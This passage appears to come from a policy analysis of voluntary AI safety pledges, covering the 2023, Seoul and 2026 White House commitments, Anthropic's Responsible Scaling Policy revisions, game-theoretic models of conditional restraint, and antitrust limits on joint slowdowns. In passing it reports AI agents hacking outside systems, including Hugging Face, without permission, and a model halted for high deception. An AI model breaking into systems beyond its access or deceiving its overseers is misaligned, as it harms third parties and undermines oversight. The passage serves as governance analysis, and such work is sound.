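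The scores also don't measure what companies would have done without the pledge. Suppose one company already followed 20 of the 30 practices and changed nothing after signing, while another went from 5 to 12. The first scores 67 percent and the second 40 percent, but the pledge affected only the second. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which may explain the gap.

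The scores are also weak evidence about today's models. OpenAI ranked first on its 2024 record, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can publish good evidence that it tests its models and still disregard warnings from its staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

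### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. The signatories included companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

The Seoul text was more precise than the White House one. By the Paris summit in February 2025, it required each company to publish a safety framework, a policy that matches safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The framework had to include thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

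That last promise is the most demanding in the three pledges, because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, much as each country sets its own target under the Paris climate agreement. A company can therefore avoid ever having to give up a product by setting its thresholds high enough or describing them loosely enough.

The deadline was much easier to check. Around the time of the Paris summit, Wildeford listed new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks.

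*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria ask for more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its pledge. However, most companies did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. This gap affects the pledge directly, because without a specified level, outsiders can hardly show that a company should have paused.

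An alleged breach of the Seoul commitments had few consequences for Google. In March 2025 the company released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and it published a first account of the safety testing about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of violating the commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments call for public transparency but don't require a report by the day of release, so both sides could defend their reading, and nobody had the authority to decide between them.

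### A voluntary review before release

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a process for the US government to examine AI models itself. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes it as the first federal review framework for frontier models. Companies can submit an unreleased model for government assessment up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners. The order forbids compulsory licensing. The 30 days are a maximum, meant to avoid slowing American innovation, so a company that gave the government only a few days would apparently still be taking part.

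A government that tests a model directly doesn't have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. But when testing is voluntary, a company with something to hide can refuse. Refusing could become a warning sign if most developers took part. If four of five leading companies submit their models, customers may reasonably suspect that the one that refused expected a bad result, and that suspicion gives it a reason to submit. This pressure exists only if outsiders know who took part and enough companies join at the start to make a refusal stand out.

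### The White House accord of 2026

By September 2026, several developers had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models did so without permission after reaching the internet from a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign.

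The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
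4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies manage other risks in a similar way. The reason, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, is that managers should not be the only people who judge whether their own controls are working.

The signatories say that they "believe each company should" implement the four layers, which is weaker than promising to do so. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, objects in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody could prove this statement false, since a company that never hired an auditor might still believe that it should. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies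 say that they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices.

The accord doesn't legally bind the companies, but they did promise to carry out its controls and audits. Their closing statement, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, calls these measures critical and says the companies "are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor would therefore have broken its word. Martin's conclusion that the accord doesn't compel the companies to do anything is legally correct but understates this commitment.

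The accord sets no standards for the audits, which would make it harder to show that a company had done them badly. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a complaint by Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. The outside auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the results. An audit may therefore make directors more likely to learn of a failure without making anyone else much more likely to learn of it.

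Sanger (2026) writes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. The pact's text provides only for independent assessments. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI come from separate promises by those companies.

The promise to meet regularly is firmer, perhaps because the companies wanted to meet anyway. Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government to waive those rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that the government would not object, but he considers this unclear.

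Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Moral obligation can still influence people, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But calling a promise morally binding adds to L only if customers, staff or officials would then treat a breach more harshly.

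### From principles to dates

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on December 3, 2026, and announced deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord.

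Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also reports the January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make the accord much easier to check, because from January 1 journalists and lawmakers can ask each company who its auditor is. They can't tell from the name alone whether the auditor has enough access or a broad enough task. The auditor deadline will reveal little about Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators, but more about any signatory that had to find one.

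| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies | 20 companies | 6 companies |
| Most specific promise | Red-teaming for named risks | Publish a framework with risk thresholds, and stop if a model's risks can't be kept below them | Have an outside auditor assess internal controls |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None at signing; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
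| Monitoring | None | None, though anyone can see whether a framework exists | An auditor that the company hires, reporting to its board |
| Penalty in the text | None | None | None |

### The chemical industry's experience

The AI pledges are too recent, and their effects too hard to measure, to show whether such promises change what an industry does. Researchers have much better data on a pledge by American chemical companies. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A few years later the industry's US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours, but for years the programme had no formal penalties and did not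 require outside audits.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 American factories, owned by members and non-members, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what would be normal for its size and industry.

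Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry, so members could point to real progress that the programme had not caused. Anyone who looked only at members could easily have credited the pledge with that progress. If every leading AI company has signed a pledge, a study of its effects can look only at signatories and could make the same mistake.

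Later research found a similar result for pollution but a very different one for accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) adjusted for the companies' choice to join and estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. Their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds.

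A plausible explanation is who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. Shared codes can help a company do what it already wants to do but doesn't know how to do well. If AI pledges work the same way, they should do more to prevent the theft of model weights, which hurts the owner, than to prevent harm to people outside the company.

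The comparison is imperfect because there are far fewer leading AI companies, and they can watch one another more closely than hundreds of chemical firms could. But King and Lenox could measure results only because the law made factories report their emissions, and no comparable public register exists for harm from AI.

### Speed and learning

Supporters of pledges argue that governments can get them quickly. The 2026 accord came three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Congress could not agree on a law. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said technological progress had made the chamber's earlier AI proposals obsolete. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the accord "far better than waiting years for some international agreement".

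Companies can sign a pledge quickly and still be slow to act on it. The companies and officials took two more months to set the accord's first deadlines, and at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no framework ten months after their deadline. Pledges still compare well with having no legislation, but a government can also act quickly without a pledge, as Trump did when he created the June review with a single order.

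Wildeford's stronger argument is that companies and governments can use pledges to find out what works. Rules written too early may block useful technology or protect nobody. He cites American environmental reviews, which have delayed clean energy projects for years. Airlines, by contrast, voluntarily developed safety practices that later became the basis for federal regulation. But Wildeford also sees a limit to this approach. After a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law, but if an AI failure were catastrophic enough, nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

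The later AI pledges improved on the earlier ones in some ways. The Seoul text added a deadline and thresholds, and the 2026 accord added outside auditors and a role for the board. But in 2025 Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges define success, fit the duties to each kind of company, and require companies to report publicly on their actions. The accord did none of these things when it was signed. For example, Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same four layers as OpenAI. The accord is also less detailed than the 2023 commitments, as Martin notes, and its four layers contain nothing about protecting weights or telling the government about dangers.

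### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

A pledge may be useful as a first draft of a law. Liu compares two American examples. In 2014 the government published voluntary guidance on cybersecurity. Three years later President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors followed, and several states gave companies that used the guidance a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 also began as a voluntary code, but no member of Congress sponsored the bill to enforce it.

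Liu attributes the difference mainly to leverage. The government could impose the cybersecurity guidance on its own agencies and suppliers, but it had no similar hold over companies that collected consumers' data. AI developers want federal contracts, so the government could use the same leverage over them if it chose to. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have already turned some voluntary AI practices into legal duties. The accord says only that codifying its measures "may make sense" over time.

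Critics fear the opposite effect, that a pledge will persuade lawmakers a law is unnecessary. This could leave the public worse off even if the companies keep every promise. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing, so the expected cost is 40. If a pledge that costs the industry 10 lowers that chance to 20 percent, its total expected cost falls to 30. Suppose also that the law would prevent 50 units of harm and the pledge prevents 5. Without the pledge, the expected benefit to the public is 0.4 × 50, or 20. With it, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14. In this example, the pledge helps the public only if the chance of a law stays above one in three.

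President Biden issued an executive order on AI about three months after the first companies signed the 2023 pledges. The order was meant to strengthen the pledges. Sanger quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, as saying that the administration had recognised in 2023 that pledges alone would not be enough. Trump later rescinded the order but left the pledges in place, though no one was enforcing them.

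The effect of the 2026 accord is harder to judge. Trump already opposed new AI legislation, but the accord gave him an answer to people who wanted a law. The signatories disagreed with some of its supporters about what it had achieved. Amodei, who had called for regulation earlier that month, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same phrase. Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the job as done.

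Some parts of the government have continued to investigate the industry since the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. The agency's chairman is also a vice chair of a new federal task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. The task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. These efforts do not amount to the new legislation that Amodei had wanted.

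In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers self-regulation a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. One argument for self-regulation is that existing law can apply to a public pledge. A company that tells customers it audits its models, and doesn't, may be deceiving them. Precise wording is valuable because a regulator could much more easily prove that a company had lied about hiring an auditor than about having "robust" controls.

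### Who benefits without doing the work

A company can also free-ride on a pledge, enjoying the benefits while leaving others to do what it requires. If it cuts corners while its rivals hold back, it can move faster and spend less. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the problem of restraint between governments.

Martin argues that the accord leaves this incentive unchanged, because a company will move money and staff to safety work only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on making its models more capable. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, so even a developer that takes the risks seriously has little money to spare.

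Martin's rule has exceptions. Days before the accord, OpenAI stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed high levels of deception. Sanger reports that when the company announced the decision, Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off. OpenAI's leaders may have feared that another public failure would hurt the business, or they may have thought stopping was right. Either way, OpenAI acted before it signed the accord, so the decision can't be credited to the accord.

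Some companies free ride on a pledge by staying outside it, and others by joining and doing very little. The accord does not cover developers in other countries, and some large American developers did not sign. In Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent, yet both could call themselves signatories of the same commitments. The chemical industry had a similar problem, since a heavy polluter could use the programme's good name while cleaner companies did the work that earned it. Publishing separate results for each company would make this harder, because a signatory could then claim credit only for what it had done itself.

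## Company safety policies and promises that depend on competitors

Developers' safety frameworks, the policies that match safeguards to dangerous capabilities, are mostly written as if-then promises. For instance, a developer might promise to add certain protections before releasing a model if tests show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

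A developer can change a safety framework that it wrote itself. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that, in the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in that set to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said it made the first change because it thought the short deadline led to rushed tests, and the second because it thought the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk in question.

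Those may be good reasons. But a company that announces an amendment has not breached its policy, so the loss L in the condition G ≤ p × L is limited to any criticism, resignations or mistrust the amendment causes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 covered more capable ones, while Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

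The policy also had an escape clause, which let Anthropic suspend its commitments in stated circumstances. In 2023 this was a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. To do so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

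Escape clauses can make a promise more credible, because they give a party a lawful alternative to breaking its word in an emergency. In a 2001 study of trade agreements, the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that such clauses work only if using them carries a penalty. Suppose weaker safeguards would be worth 20 to a developer in an ordinary year and 100 in a year when a reckless rival was about to overtake it. With no penalty, the developer would use the clause every year. With a penalty of 50, it would use the clause only in the emergency, and with a penalty of 150, it would never use it.

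Using the 2024 clause would have hurt a company with customers and investors, because the company would have had to admit that its own models were dangerous. METR's original advice on such policies, reproduced in Holden Karnofsky's *responsible scaling policy v3*, would have made the clause harder to use. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

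### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the entire industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

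The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even people backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of all its critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. These steps are useful, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

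Williams and Freund point out that the change also reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with less demanding safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The reversal matters most when nobody is sure what competitors are doing, because the default then applies.

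Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. They also cover models that only its staff use, if those models pose significant extra risk.

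Anthropic may argue in a Risk Report that its models add little to the danger that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

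### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed one. In the condition for keeping a promise, a costly pause raised G, while Anthropic's control of the evidence kept p low.

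The test results were unclear enough for such pressure to matter. In its explanation of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

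A similar difficulty arose with AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that no one could yet protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in that time except by pausing, potentially for years,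 or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that it did, and that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support or work for the company. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

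Hubinger had also pointed to Anthropic's promise that, by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the conditions for a further halt. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3. After version 3.0 of the policy, he said he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But the policy always allowed revisions, and he saw the first version as a draft. If he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he would have argued for a much less ambitious policy at the start. He thinks rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong actions, or lead its staff to satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose.

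Karnofsky also thinks the old policy worked best when its targets were difficult but achievable. The requirement to stop users from tricking models into helping with biological weapons got many departments to work together on a problem that some would otherwise have neglected. Preparing for ASL-4 didn't have this effect because the goal seemed out of reach. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the company because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes.

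The escape clause allowed weaker safeguards when a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones, but it does not settle the dispute in Anthropic's favour. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Instead of invoking the clause, Anthropic removed the promise to which the clause was an exception. Anthropic's own rules allowed this, so it is clearer that the company broke an expectation it had encouraged than that it broke the text.

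Hardly anyone in the dispute wanted Anthropic to pause only because an old document required it. Habryka called the former policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Karnofsky argued that flexibility helps a company make better decisions, but that does not address Habryka's complaint, because others had valued the policy for seeming to bind Anthropic even if its managers later changed their minds.

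Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and using the escape clause, or dropping the promise openly. They prefer the last because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. They also value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

But they think the company gave up a credible way to warn others. An actual pause might have prompted other developers and governments to act, whereas a report that finds the risk too high and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Anthropic could also have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as minimum staffing for safety work. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may also weaken their promises, without becoming any more open.

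### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic amended the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A company can therefore also use its power to rewrite a policy to strengthen it, as Anthropic did in version 3.2.

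The changes are at least easy to follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps old goals online with their target dates. In October, for example, Anthropic announced that it had finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target. The system had to outperform the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to find such flaws, and Anthropic made the comparison itself.

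Version 3.0 may have quickly made a practical difference. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. That resembles the threshold for a highly capable model, though METR's comparison was with Anthropic's own pace a year earlier, not the industry's pace from 2018 to 2024. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, says Anthropic had activated part of its policy that month. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, a model this capable would have needed protection against state-backed thieves, while the new policy requires only the company's own, more modest plan.

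### How other developers treat competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safety promises partly dependent on other companies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

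The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. Google presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

| Framework | What changes the company's duties | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
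| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must say so and stay above the competitor's level |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other companies do not adopt similar safeguards | May decline to adopt its own; no procedure specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All relevant competitors adopt strong safeguards, or none is close behind | Must raise its safeguards, and delay its work if necessary |

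Of the clauses that allow weaker safeguards, OpenAI's is the most carefully limited, but its minimum still depends on the least careful competitor. If OpenAI's protections rated 8 out of 10 and a competitor released a dangerous model with protections rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. That judgement is easier to make once a dangerous model is widely available.

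### When a conditional promise works

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way provided that others do so too. Its value depends on what each developer would gain by racing ahead while the other held back. In the simplest case, two developers each choose between restraint and racing, and one of them faces these payoffs:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
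| Developer restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Here a developer wants to restrain itself if its rival does, but not otherwise. Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. Restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is worthwhile when

4q ≥ q + 2, or q ≥ 2/3

A developer that sees a 60 percent chance of its competitor holding back will race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Trust is enough to solve this problem, because anything that raises the estimate to 70 percent, such as an outside evaluator's report, would lead the developer to hold back too.

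If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market, the expected payoff from racing becomes 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2. Restraint would then be worthwhile only if q were at least 2, which is impossible because q is a probability. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so trust alone cannot make restraint worthwhile.

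A conditional promise can still work in this second case. Suppose one developer binds itself to do whatever its rival does, and the rival can see that it is bound. The rival then gets 2 if it races, because both race, and 4 if it holds back, because both hold back. It can no longer get 5 by racing alone, so it holds back. A binding promise to hold back whatever the rival did would instead lead the rival to race, because it could do so alone and get 5.

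The promise must be binding because the developer that made it is also tempted to race. Once the rival has held back, that developer could get a payoff of 5 by racing. A rival that expects this will not hold back.

The promiser must also be able to tell what its rival is doing. Let d be the chance that it notices the rival racing in time to respond. The rival then expects 2d + 5(1 − d) from racing, and does at least as well with the 4 from restraint if d is at least one-third. False alarms raise this threshold. If the promiser wrongly concludes a quarter of the time that a restrained rival is racing, and races in response, the rival expects only 3 from restraint, and d must be at least two-thirds.

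Finally, if two developers promise only to match each other's safety measures, neither has to go first, and both can keep racing without breaking their promises. Treaties often solve this by taking effect only once a certain number of states have joined, but company policies have no such mechanism.

### The conditions in Anthropic's policy

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three promises that depend on competitors.

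| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has contained that risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
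| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise about a lead does not depend on anyone else's restraint. With no competitor close enough to overtake it, Anthropic could hold back without getting the payoff of 0. But the promise gives competitors no reason to slow down, and it lapses if one of them catches up. Mowshowitz cites Wildeford's view that if Anthropic, even while ahead, did not follow the rules it wants for everyone, its experiment in governing itself would largely have failed.

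The promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards most resembles the conditional promise in the example, but it depends on all the competitors at once, so one reckless developer can undo promises among all the others. If each of five competitors has an independent 90 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards, the condition holds only 59 percent of the time. For any one competitor, the chance that the other four will hold back is 66 percent. Using the payoffs above, and assuming that restraint is worth nothing if anyone else races, that competitor would expect about 2.6 from restraint and 2 from racing. If each chance were 80 percent, restraint would be worth only 1.6.

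The promise to copy better safeguards is the easiest to believe because it applies only when the safeguards are affordable and does not require a delay. For the same reasons, it would do little to restrain a company in a close race.

Anthropic decides whether any of these conditions holds. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge the evidence, and the officer interprets the text. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. The board can also amend the appendix after consulting the trust.

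A competitor cannot count on Anthropic to match its restraint, because the promise is not binding and Anthropic might not recognise the restraint or might demand more evidence of it. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could tell each of them whether the others met the condition, but only if the companies let it share that conclusion. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

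### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed a way for companies to slow down without trusting one another's intentions. Embedded evaluators would check what each developer was doing. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did, but the limits on speed would depend on other developers.

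Amodei acted then because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Other developers had reason to share his concern, because their own models had also broken into outside systems.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", which, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes, committed him to nothing. An executive risks little by agreeing in principle when he can say that he will slow down once the others do.

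A joint slowdown would also be subject to the antitrust rules that Amodei had asked the government to waive. A court could treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to restrict output, which may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The companies would probably need the government's involvement, and perhaps a new law.

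Even a public offer to match a competitor's restraint could raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive signaled on a call with investors that the company would stop undercutting a rival's prices if the rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the companies had made no agreement. A promise about safeguards is easier to defend than one about prices, but a promise to delay a product if competitors do the same is closer to what the law forbids.

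Critics think the companies want an exemption for their own benefit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *The American Conservative* argues that regulation and coordination would create a cartel, because established companies can bear burdens that would ruin newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

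A company that wants to protect its lead and one that fears a catastrophe would both ask for the same antitrust exemption, so the request is weak evidence of a company's motives. The terms it would accept are better evidence. A company mainly worried about safety could accept limits that left it no better placed than its competitors, with a government agency supervising the talks and publishing the results. Companies trying to form a cartel would gain less from such an arrangement.

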